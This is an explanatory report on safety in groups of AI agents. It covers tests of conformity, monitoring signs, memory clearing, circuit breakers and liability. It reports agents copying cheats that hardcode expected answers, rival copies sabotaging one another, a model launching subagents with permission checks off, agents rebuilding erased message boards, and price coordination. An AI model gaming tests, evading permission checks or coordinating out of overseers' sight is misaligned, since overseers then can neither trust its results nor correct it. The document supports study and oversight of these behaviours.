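Sanctions are equally hard to interpret. An agent that criticises another for sharing dangerous instructions could be enforcing a norm it picked up on Moltbook, applying its safety training, or doing what its operator asked. Researchers could show the same post to a copy of the agent that has never used Moltbook, which would help separate these explanations, but they would need to know the agent's model and instructions, which aren't in the public posts.

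Researchers could test for imitation more directly by giving randomly chosen posts an extra upvote and checking whether other accounts then upvote those posts more often than the rest. Because the choice would be random, neither the operators' instructions nor the posts' quality could explain a consistent difference. The test would measure influence between accounts, but researchers would still have to find out which accounts were agents acting on their own.

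## How could a group be tested before deployment and watched afterwards?

Testing an agent alone shows how it behaves when no other agent has chosen before it. In a group, most agents choose after others have, which can greatly change their answers. Vaid recommends that evaluations of new models let agents see other agents' graded work, because a single accepted cheat in a shared record can lead most agents to cheat.

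Testers can sometimes do without a live group by writing the other agents' choices into a single agent's prompt. This is cheaper and lets them change one thing at a time. The procedure below starts this way, then moves to live groups. Each step uses a published method, but the combination is only a proposal, and a developer would have to decide what counts as passing.

### Measure the pull of a majority

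The tester picks a decision that matters in the agent's job, such as whether to report a faulty test or bypass it, or whether to use a password that someone left online. The options should be actions the agent could take, not just labels. The tester then shows the agent made-up lists of its peers' choices, varying which option has the majority and how large that majority is, and records what the agent chooses.

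De Marzo and colleagues renamed the peers and shuffled the list before each query, so that no name or position could consistently favour one option. Varying the temperature between 0.1 and 0.5 barely changed the curves. Their software discarded replies that matched neither option, but a safety tester should count these separately.

Standard statistics software can fit the curve, because the formula for an agent's replies can be rewritten as a straight line:

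ln[P/(1 − P)] = 2β(m + h)

P is the share of replies that choose option A when the collective opinion is m. The slope of the line is 2β, and dividing the line's height at m = 0 by this slope gives h. The tester then checks whether h is small enough for a bad majority to last at that value of β.

If a tester shows the agent an evenly split list 200 times and the agent picks each option half the time, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval therefore extends about 7 points either way. That is precise enough to detect a strong preference for one option, but perhaps not to tell whether a group could get stuck.

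For example, take an agent with β = 2 and a bias of 0.2 towards the good option. The limit at β = 2 is about 0.27, so the bias falls short by a margin of 0.07 and a bad majority could last. If the tester makes 200 queries at each of five splits, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of peers on the good side, the margin has a standard error of about 0.04. Its 95 per cent interval runs from just below zero to 0.14, so 1,000 queries are not quite enough to show that a bad majority could last. With 4,000 queries, the standard error halves, which is enough to show it.

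The wording of the prompt can also move a decision across the limit, and running more queries doesn't reduce that uncertainty. A cautious tester would use several wordings and judge the agent by its worst result.

An agent that never picks the bad option in 200 test replies could still pick it as often as about 1.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, a thousand such agents each facing the decision once would produce about 15 violations, and one visible violation can be enough for other agents to start copying it.

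De Marzo and colleagues point out that someone could also use a list of invented peer opinions to manipulate an agent that isn't in a group, so this step is worthwhile even for agents that a developer plans to run alone.

### Repeat the test at several group sizes

In the naming game, the size at which a group's outcome became predictable ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents. The tester should therefore test the planned size, some smaller sizes to show the trend, and a larger one in case the group grows. If agents will read a full list of their peers, the tester can lengthen the invented list and measure β and h again.

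A tester can simulate large groups of agents that meet in pairs as Flint et al. did, by taking the probability of each word directly from the model's internal scores instead of estimating it from repeated replies. This avoids sampling error in the agents' choices, but it works only if the tester can access the scores and each decision depends on a short history.

The tester still needs some live groups to check the simulation, and each group counts as one observation, however many agents it has. If half of 20 groups settle on the bad option, the standard error of that share is about 11 percentage points, even if each group has 50 agents, for a total of 1,000. Some runs should start from an even split and others from a large bad majority, since a group that does well from one start can get stuck from the other.

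### Plant one accepted violation

Next, the tester puts one violation labelled "accepted" in the shared record, shows the record to fresh agents and counts how many commit the same violation. The tester should show other fresh agents an empty record, a record of honest work, or the same violation without its label. Without these comparisons, the tester can't tell whether the agents copied the violation or would have cheated anyway.

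The planted violation should be one that an agent wrote. In one of Vaid's experiments, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one that the experimenters had written. A tester who invents an example could therefore wrongly conclude that a model resists copying, when it only ignored an unconvincing example.

The count of cheats can also be wrong. In the first experiment, only 78 per cent of the submissions that Vaid's software automatically flagged were actually cheats. After a revision, more than 99 per cent were. Language models that weren't told which record an agent had seen then read every flagged submission and a tenth of the rest. People should check a sample of the models' verdicts, because a model that reads the code may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote it.

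Most of Vaid's comparisons used 84 agents per condition, six on each of 14 problems. The standard error is about 5.5 percentage points when half of the agents cheat, but the number of different problems also matters. In the networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on only one of the two problems, so a tester who had used only the other would have missed the danger, even with thousands of agents.

### Run the group long enough

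An experiment by Anthropic shows that the length of a test can affect its result. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. They began to sabotage one another, for instance by disabling accounts and running scripts that stopped the others' programs. Each run lasted four hours. With the model Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, but in some of them one agent had first won by force and later reversed what it had done, so a tester who stopped the run in between would have recorded a takeover.

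A test that stops too early can also miss harm. In Emergence AI's simulated towns, one agent tried to open an attacker's link about 46 hours after the attack had ended. If such a delayed effect occurs at random, once every two days on average, a 24-hour test has a 61 per cent chance of missing it, and a week-long test has a 3 per cent chance.

The tester won't know that average beforehand. Besides waiting, it makes sense to trigger events likely to bring old material back, such as restarting agents, handing work to new ones, and setting tasks that make them search old notes. The tester should also correct the group during the run, then continue the run to see whether the correction lasts.

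Some groups will not have settled by the end of a test. In Flint et al.'s simulations, groups of intermediate size sometimes agreed within a few rounds and sometimes stayed divided for much longer. A tester who leaves out the undecided runs could misjudge where groups tend to end up.

### What to watch after deployment

Once a group is at work, an overseer can track four signs that its members are influencing one another or resisting correction.

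| Sign | How to calculate it | Data needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of agreement | Share of agents on the most common option | Each agent's choice, and answers from copies that saw no peers | The answer may be right, or identical training may produce it |
| Dissent and fault reports | Share of agents facing a known fault that object to it or report it | Messages, final reports and a list of known faults | Reports may reach nobody who can act |
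| Neighbour gap | Violation rate of agents with a violating neighbour, minus the rate of those without one | Who read whose work and when, and which work broke a rule | Neighbours may share a task that tempts them to cheat |
| Recovery time | Time from a correction until violations stay below a chosen rate | Time of the correction, and every later decision | Violations also fall if agents stop working |

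High agreement in a group doesn't show that the agents influenced each other unless isolated copies agree less. If 96 of 100 agents choose the same method, and so do 95 of 100 isolated copies, influence explains almost none of the agreement. If only 60 of the isolated copies choose it, influence probably explains much of the agreement. The difference doesn't show whether the method is good, because a group can also talk its members out of a mistake. Even specific choices can match without copying. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment on a shared project, 18 of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for their code branch.

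Low dissent is just as ambiguous, since a group with nothing to complain about also produces few complaints. An overseer can measure how often agents report problems by occasionally planting harmless faults and counting how many of the agents that encounter them report them. But a high reporting rate doesn't mean that the problems get dealt with. Vaid cites a study in which research agents reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it from spreading.

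The neighbour gap is the most direct sign of spread, but also the easiest to misread, because it can appear even when agents don't influence one another. Suppose half the agents have an impossible task, on which 40 per cent cheat, and the rest have an easy task, on which nobody does. Each agent reads the work of six others with the same task but isn't influenced by it. Nearly every agent with the impossible task will then have a cheating neighbour. Agents with a cheating neighbour will cheat 40 per cent of the time, and those without one about 2 per cent of the time.

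That is almost the same as the gap Vaid found, 44 versus 2 per cent. Vaid has stronger evidence of influence than the gap alone, because Vaid planted the first cheat and watched cheating rise from round to round. An overseer of a deployed group should compare only agents with the same task, and count only violations that each agent could see before it decided. Randomly hiding some entries from some agents would be better still, because differences between tasks could not explain any gap that followed.

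Recovery time should run until violations stay low, since a bad practice can return. An overseer should measure violations per decision rather than per hour. For example, when agents in Emergence AI's Claude town took their vow of silence, an hourly count of forbidden messages would have fallen whether or not they had accepted the restrictions.

Slower recovery from small disturbances can also be a sign that a healthy group is close to tipping. For 50 ordinary agents on the good option, with β = 2 and a bias of 0.1 towards it, De Marzo's formula implies that a small disturbance shrinks to about a third of its size in 1.1 rounds if no committed agents oppose the group, 2.3 rounds if 12 do, and about 8 rounds if 14 do. Fifteen committed agents would tip the group, so the warning comes late, and random variation could easily hide it in a group this small.

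### What developers and institutes test now

Anthropic has published some of the work closest to a group-level safety test. Besides the experiment with three rival copies, its Frontier Red Team tested whether an agent can learn to distrust a peer. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could identify it by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. A developer could use the same set-up to test whether an agent resists peers that recommend breaking a rule.

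Group tests are less prominent in the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the multi-agent evaluations under capabilities, alongside coding and web search. The chapters on alignment and agentic safety cover malicious use, hidden instructions in web pages and files, honesty, and attempts to evade safeguards. None of their headings mentions a test of whether agents copy one another's violations, although a section with a broader heading could include one.

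When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found one behaviour that matters for groups. In very rare cases, the model started subagents (helper agents that work for the main one) with their permission checks switched off. This and other workarounds together occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, which could still mean almost 100 cases in a million.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment tests, and that METR was among the outside testers. Impossible tasks are a useful addition because they led to the cheating in Vaid's teams and much of the activity before the Hugging Face attack. The main behavioural audit covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's researchers already use an open-source tool, Petri, to run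 models through simulated deployments, and a tester could add posts from invented peers to these simulations.

A model that behaves well in one kind of test won't necessarily behave well in another. Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, but its *System Card* (2026) reports that it refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic evaluated. Anthropic ran the refusal tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

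Even where developers test teams, the published figures may not allow a comparison with single agents. In a correction to its results for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that an improved check had found 11 unintended solutions in a team's run of a web-research test and 3 in a single agent's run. The 3 are only the cases that the original check had missed, so the two counts may not measure the same thing, and the difference may not mean that teams cheat more.

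Research institutes have also automated much of agent testing. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, tested 12 agents in 1,072 scenarios and found an average attack success rate of 47.1 per cent. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes a system that discovers new risks, turns them into tests and runs each kind of agent in an isolated environment. Isolation makes results easier to reproduce, but it also removes the agents' influence on one another, which a group test has to measure.

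These evaluations would need several additions to cover groups. The most useful would be majority-force curves for harmful actions, results at more than one group size, and measurements of how often agents copy a planted violation and how long a group takes to recover after a correction. Without them, a customer who plans to run 500 copies of a model has to guess how the copies will affect one another. Anthropic's documents don't show what OpenAI, Google or government institutes test, so other organisations may already measure some of this.

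### What the tests can't settle

Real decisions usually have more than two options, and grouping the good ones together doesn't make the formula work for them. If 40 per cent of agents follow a bad practice and the rest are divided equally among three good ones, grouping gives a collective opinion of −0.2, a majority against the bad practice. But an agent reading the list sees that the bad practice is twice as popular as any alternative. The tester would have to show the agent the full range of options and fit a different model. Live groups can provide a check that doesn't depend on the formula.

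A tester can also overlook the decision that later causes trouble. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) roughly measures this problem for single agents. It turned an existing safety benchmark into a set of rules, gave the rules to an agent and searched for situations in which the agent still acted unsafely. Across three benchmarks, it found that more than 20 per cent of unsafe patterns were not covered. Groups add more possible situations, so tests of them are unlikely to have better coverage.

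Groups also change after deployment. A new model, a longer shared record or a different way of displaying other agents' work can each alter β or h, so a developer should repeat the tests after any of these changes. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train agents for teamwork instead of relying mainly on prompts. OpenAI had already trained the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack this way. Results from teams without this training may not apply to such agents.

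The hardest groups to test are those whose members belong to different companies. Each company can measure how its own agent responds to invented peers, but it may see only its own side of the real exchange. Even reading every message would not be enough to detect coordination, because in Anthropic's pricing experiments, agents competing as sellers matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board after the researchers had removed all direct communication. Using different models doesn't ensure independent judgment, since De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models lean in similar directions across the 100 opinion pairs.

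Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did recognise tests at significant rates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's finding that suppressing this awareness in Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. A list of peers called "pZk" and "j3f" looks artificial, so a tester could instead replay a real project's record with only the peers' choices changed. An overseer can then compare how often agents copy their peers' violations in the test and after deployment. If agents copy them far more often at work than they did on similar tasks in the test, the developer should not rely on the test result.

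## What can overseers change, and who is obliged to act?

An overseer who finds that a group spreads bad practices can replace the model or change how the agents work together. Changing how they work together usually disrupts some useful work, because the same channels carry both. Researchers have run controlled trials of having agents answer separately, changing the network structure and issuing warnings, but the evidence for clearing memory, locking tools or halting a group comes largely from incidents and from experience in other fields.

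### Collecting answers before agents see one another

An agent that answers before reading the others' answers can't have copied them. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when agents then read one another's answers. They gave three small open models 2,400 questions on knowledge, values and safety. In each debate, three copies of one model answered separately and then read one another's responses over three rounds. In control runs, the copies had the same number of rounds but saw only their own earlier responses, so extra thinking time can't explain the difference between the debates and the controls.

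| Model | Accuracy after debate, compared with a vote on the first answers | Unanimous wrong answers after debate, compared with the control runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points (could be zero) | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points |

The software has to ask each agent for an independent first answer and count those answers before the discussion replaces them. Asking alone is not enough, since all the debating agents had given such an answer. When a debate began with a two-to-one split and ended in unanimity, the group had adopted the initial majority's answer 73 to 83 per cent of the time.

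Batra and colleagues also calculated how many independent voters the three agents were equivalent to, using the formula from the earlier example of 101 agents with correlated errors. After twelve rounds of debate on questions where they initially disagreed, the agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, which implies a correlation of at least 0.9. In the control runs, they were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10.

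An instruction to think independently may come too late if agents have already read their peers' messages. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had just read these messages and made them answer at once. Among the Qwen agents that later changed their answer, 65 per cent already gave the new one when interrupted, compared with 22 per cent in the control runs. The difference was smaller for Llama (52 and 35 per cent) and similar for Gemma (49 and 13 per cent). These agents therefore wrote much of their reasoning after they had decided.

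The prompt in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tells each agent to work out the key steps again "BEFORE reading peers". But the same prompt already contains the peers' responses, and a language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. For the agent to follow the instruction, the software would have to withhold those responses until the agent had submitted its own work.

Showing an agent its earlier answer also helps. Ni and Zou found that one small model gave in far more often when it couldn't see its own. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's response as the agent's own without changing a word, the odds that the agent would choose that response's option over the alternative rose by a factor of 2 to 4. But showing an agent its earlier answer also makes its mistakes harder to correct. In one of Vaid's coding experiments, 72 of 84 agents repeated a cheat that the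 software presented as their own earlier attempt.

A vote on first answers takes few resources, but it can't combine facts that different agents hold. A group that needs discussion can still record each agent's first answer, so that an overseer can see whether a unanimous decision was already unanimous before the discussion.

### Limiting who sees whom

Overseers can also weaken agents' influence on one another by letting each agent see fewer of the others. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had groups of seven agents judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes examined in the first half of 2025. Each agent saw two to six of the others, and each group continued until it agreed or completed ten rounds.

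After each round, a formula combined an agent's judgment with those of its neighbours, weighted by how confident each agent said it was. This complicates the comparison, because an agent's own judgment counts for less when it has more neighbours. At the setting that usually worked best, its own judgment had 60 per cent of the weight with two equally confident neighbours but only a third with six. The cleanest comparison comes from the setting where the formula gave the neighbours' judgments no weight, so they could influence an agent only through what it read.

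| Model | Accuracy with 2 neighbours | Accuracy with 6 neighbours | Rounds to agreement with 2 neighbours | Rounds to agreement with 6 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 77% | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 80% | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 82% | 5.1 | 3.0 |

Densely connected groups agreed about two rounds sooner. They were also slightly more accurate, but this may be chance, since Han and colleagues say only that their standard errors were below 9 points. Across the settings tested with GPT-4o, denser groups made more of their mistakes with high confidence. Cutting links therefore gives an overseer more time to notice a mistake, but it may not improve the group's answer.

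The shape of the network might matter as well as the number of links. Half of Vaid's 256-agent networks were clustered, meaning that an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, and the other half had random links. Cheating reached 26 per cent of agents in the clustered networks and 34 per cent in the random ones, but the experiment had too few networks to establish a difference this small. Cutting links also slows the spread of warnings, an effect that neither study measured.

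An overseer can instead limit what linked agents share with each other. In Batra and colleagues' tests of Qwen, seeing a peer's bare answer multiplied the odds of an agent choosing that answer over its own by about 1.8, while seeing the peer's reasoning without the answer multiplied them by about 3.7. Showing agents only one another's choices would have removed around two thirds of the influence, but also the arguments that let an agent recognise its own mistake.

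### Mixing models

Copies of one model share leanings and mistakes, so a group of different models should be less likely to all make the same mistake. The naming game gives some reason to expect this. Flint et al. found that GPT-4o groups developed only mild preferences in the game, while Llama groups almost always settled on one particular word. However, De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models lean in similar directions on political and social questions, so mixing models would cancel out less of their leanings there.

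Han and colleagues tested every mixture of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in groups of seven. Mixed groups took longer to agree than groups running a single model, and groups with a GPT-4o majority were more accurate than those with a GPT-3.5 majority. Adding a weaker model for variety can therefore slow a group down and make its decisions less accurate.

Han and colleagues also tested groups in which one agent, the hub, read the others' reports and decided for everyone. When the reports came from both models, a GPT-4o hub was right 82 per cent of the time and a GPT-3.5 hub 77 per cent. The GPT-3.5 hub's decision matched 81 per cent of the reports from its own copies and 69 per cent of those from GPT-4o agents, although the GPT-4o agents were right more often. They call this a same-model bias. But copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes independently, so the gap doesn't prove that the hub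 favoured its copies. Whatever the cause, adding another model does little if one agent makes the final decision.

The simulated towns of Akkil and colleagues show that a group can disagree often and still behave badly. In the town of Claude agents, 98 per cent of 332 votes were in favour, which could mean that agents approved whatever came up or that the proposals were good. The mixed town had much more disagreement, but it also had hundreds of violations and lost seven of its ten agents. Neither this study nor Han's tested whether a mixed group abandons a harmful norm sooner than a group of copies.

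### Removing bad work from the record

In Vaid's experiments, agents could still see the method behind a cheat that had been labelled as rejected, and many still used it. Deleting the cheat would remove the method as well. Vaid leaves the effect of deletion to future research, but the formula from Hu and colleagues' study of coding agents gives a rough idea of what it could be.

In that formula, a rare cheat becomes more common if R is above 1. If a reviewer deletes a share c of the cheats before anyone reads them, R falls to (1 − c)R. Cheats then die out as long as

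c > 1 − 1/R

If R is 1.67, as in the earlier example, deleting 40 per cent of cheats would be enough. The AI reviewer in Vaid's study caught nearly every cheat, far more than this example requires. But if a reviewer also deletes a share f of the honest work, R rises again, to (1 − c)R/(1 − f), so deleting good and bad work equally often achieves nothing. The formula also can't be used for the problems in Vaid's study, where honest code never passed.

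Deleting the cheat doesn't affect agents that have already read it. They may cheat again on their next problem, so the overseer would need to restart them too. Deletion also hides what the group has tried, so another agent may waste time rediscovering it. Keeping a complete log that agents can't open would preserve the history for people.

The overseer could leave the agents a note explaining the fault. When Vaid added a note to the accepted cheat that the test was wrong, copying fell from 86 to 44 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 61 to 32 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna. A header saying that the record was "for information only" had almost no effect on gpt-4.1, which still copied 80 per cent of the time. Repairing the test would be better than adding either message.

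### Getting warnings to agents in time

Warnings from honest agents prevented much of the cheating in Vaid's teams, but they worked poorly once the software had accepted a cheat. Vaid therefore recommends that software accept work only after it has passed hidden tests and any warnings have reached the team. This delays the team, since nobody can build on a piece of work until it is accepted.

Software could also make a reliable agent's warning more persuasive by showing the agent's track record. Batra and colleagues described a peer to three models as either a professor or a member of the public, with either a strong or a poor record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of an agent choosing the peer's answer by between 1.8 and 6.7, depending on the model. Changing the status to professor multiplied the odds by 2.2 for Gemma but barely changed them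 for the other two models. In all three, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

Batra and colleagues didn't test warnings, but the software could easily display the sender's track record beside each one. The software would have to produce the record itself, because an attacker that could write its own would gain the same influence. The record would also have to count only honest successes, because an agent that had passed every test by cheating would otherwise look like the most reliable member of the group.

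### Clearing memory and locking tools

In Vaid's study, new agents that received only written notes from their predecessors showed little sign of the cheating habit, which suggests that fresh sessions can help. But it can be hard to find everything that needs clearing. Each agent in Akkil and colleagues' towns had a record of events, a diary and a list of its relationships, so wiping the town's noticeboard would have left these private memories untouched. When OpenAI erased its agents' messages in July, the agents started new boards within a day.

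Clearing everything also destroys useful work. Returning to a saved version from before the first violation would lose less. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests building ways to undo what agents have done. This is simple for a change to a file but impossible for an email that a customer has already read.

Preventing an act can be more dependable than prohibiting it. The rules in Akkil and colleagues' towns banned arson, but the software gave agents a tool for committing it. The software enforced other limits itself, for example by letting agents vote only in the town hall. Removing the arson tool would have ended arson in every town, whichever model the agents used.

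Locks work well when the forbidden act needs its own tool, but often it doesn't. A developer can stop agents from editing tests by making the files read-only, but most of the cheats in Vaid's study were ordinary code with the expected answer written into it. OpenAI's agents used folder names in a software store as a message board. Locks also get in the way of good work, such as repairing a faulty test.

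### Halting the whole group

Stopping every agent at once keeps corrected agents from rejoining agents that haven't been corrected. Hammond and colleagues point to stock exchanges, where automatic circuit breakers suspend trading after extreme price movements, and to proposals that people should always be able to stop an autonomous weapon.

A similar breaker for agents could track the rate of violations. Suppose that 2 per cent of submissions normally break a rule, and that the overseer checks 50 random submissions each round and halts the group if at least four break it. If violations rose to 11 per cent, as they did in Vaid's networks in the first round after the planted cheat, the breaker would halt the group that round about 81 per cent of the time. It would also halt a healthy group in about 2 per cent of rounds. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real problems.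 The overseer has to fix the record and the instructions before restarting, or the same agents will read the same examples again.

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, would go further and outlaw large swarms. He argues that agents need human supervision and that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. A limit would reduce the damage one group can do, but cheating also spread in Vaid's teams of four. Another drawback is that a limit would rule out Anthropic's group of 45 flaw-hunting agents and the roughly 10,000 agents that Davenport says OpenAI used on a mathematical problem. A law would also have to define what counts as a group, since fifty teams of nine that read the same repository could influence one another much as a group of 450 would.

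### Better models or better surroundings

All these measures change the environment in which agents interact. The alternative is to train a model that doesn't need them. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, so warnings and hidden tests could not have reduced its cheating. Training such a model also protects customers whose own software is badly designed.

Aligning each agent does not guarantee that a group of them will be safe, which is the argument for changing their surroundings. Hammond and colleagues call an agent aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. Two perfectly aligned agents can still cause harm when their principals' interests conflict. Hammond and colleagues argue that even capable agents with very similar objectives can bring about a disaster together. Several models that are safe when tested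 separately could also each carry out one innocent-looking step of a cyberattack. These arguments concern possible harms and include no estimate of how often they will occur.

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with a catch. If nobody penalises the ten, the other captains have a reason to ignore the next warning. Agents may have the same incentive to break rules if those that follow them keep losing to those that don't. In the closest experimental evidence, from Vaid, some agents began to cheat after seeing six honest teammates fail a faulty test.

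Bariach and Law also claim that aligning agents individually doesn't make their behaviour as a group predictable. That is too strong for simple groups like the ones De Marzo and colleagues studied, where the group's behaviour followed from the replies of single agents.

The two approaches compete for money and attention more than they conflict. Bariach and Law say that training safe agents remains essential, and ask for equally serious investment in their surroundings. Vaid's results support doing both, because the choice of model and the contents of the record each made a large difference. Each approach also protects against what the other misses, whether an undiscovered weakness in a model or a channel that nobody thought to close.

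The approaches can still interfere with each other. A model that has learned to distrust its peers may ignore a correct warning. A model trained to cooperate may do so through channels that nobody approved, as OpenAI believes its research model did. Safeguards that block every bad act would also keep the developer from seeing that the model was willing to commit one, so it makes sense to test models without them.

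### Who has a duty to act

In most cases several parties could act, though being able to act doesn't in itself oblige them to. The developer can retrain the model, the company that runs the agents can change their instructions and tools, and whoever hosts the shared record can delete entries.

According to Hammond and colleagues, legal liability often depends on whether someone breached a duty to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user intended a harm or should have expected it, it's possible that neither is liable. Early in 2025, they found little case law on what developers and users ought to expect from agents. The experiments and the attack on Hugging Face have since made it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen a group of agents spreading a harmful practice, but a court would still have to decide whether a particular company should have known.

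When several agents contribute to a harm, a court also has to divide the responsibility. Hammond and colleagues suggest that joint and several liability could help. Under it, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, which can then try to recover a share from the others. The injured person doesn't have to work out how much each agent contributed, but must still show that the parties are liable.

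Regulation can create duties before anyone is harmed. Hammond and colleagues cite Article 51 of the EU AI Act as an example of how evaluation results can lead to closer scrutiny. That article sets out when a general-purpose model counts as posing a systemic risk, but it does not classify the groups of agents that use such models. A team of agents that one company sells as a product might count as an AI system, which the Act regulates separately. Agents from different companies that happen to interact in a public repository are harder to treat as one product.

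Companies would have to cooperate to test their agents together, and Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to be an obstacle. They suggest that governments could help through AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They also propose IDs for agents, so that others can identify them, and public documentation of which products depend on which models. None of these proposals obliges a company to act. Companies have a commercial reason to build better ways for agents to communicate, but less reason to pay for monitoring and incident reports that mainly benefit others. Hammond and colleagues therefore think some government support may be justified.

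### When no firm can see the whole group

Suppose ten firms each run ten coding agents on a public software project. The agents start approving changes without running a slow security check, because earlier changes went through without it. Each firm's logs show its own agents following the project's usual practice. No firm can read the instructions or private reasoning of the other 90 agents, or switch them off.

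De Marzo's formula shows why one responsible firm might achieve very little. If the agents have a majority force of 3 and a bias of 0.1 towards running the check, changing the group takes 19 committed agents out of 100. A firm that makes all ten of its agents run the check every time will slow down its own work, while nearly all the others continue as before. If a second firm with ten agents did the same, the 20 agents would be enough to change the rest. But neither firm knows how many agents are needed, and both have a reason to let someone else go first.

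OpenAI could stop its agents in July because it controlled the models, the test and the software store where they exchanged messages. In this example, the project's host comes closest to having that control. It can see the whole shared record and could reject any change that arrives without proof of the security check. The host may be a few volunteers, though, and without agent IDs they can't tell which firm to contact.

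Some groups have no host. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, competing sellers could match one another's prices just by reading public listings. Hammond and colleagues add that agents built on openly available models may be hard to restrain after release, and that the companies and users involved may fall under different countries' laws. Each of the ten firms could say that its agents had only done what the others did, and anyone harmed by the missing security check would have to show which firm should have known better.
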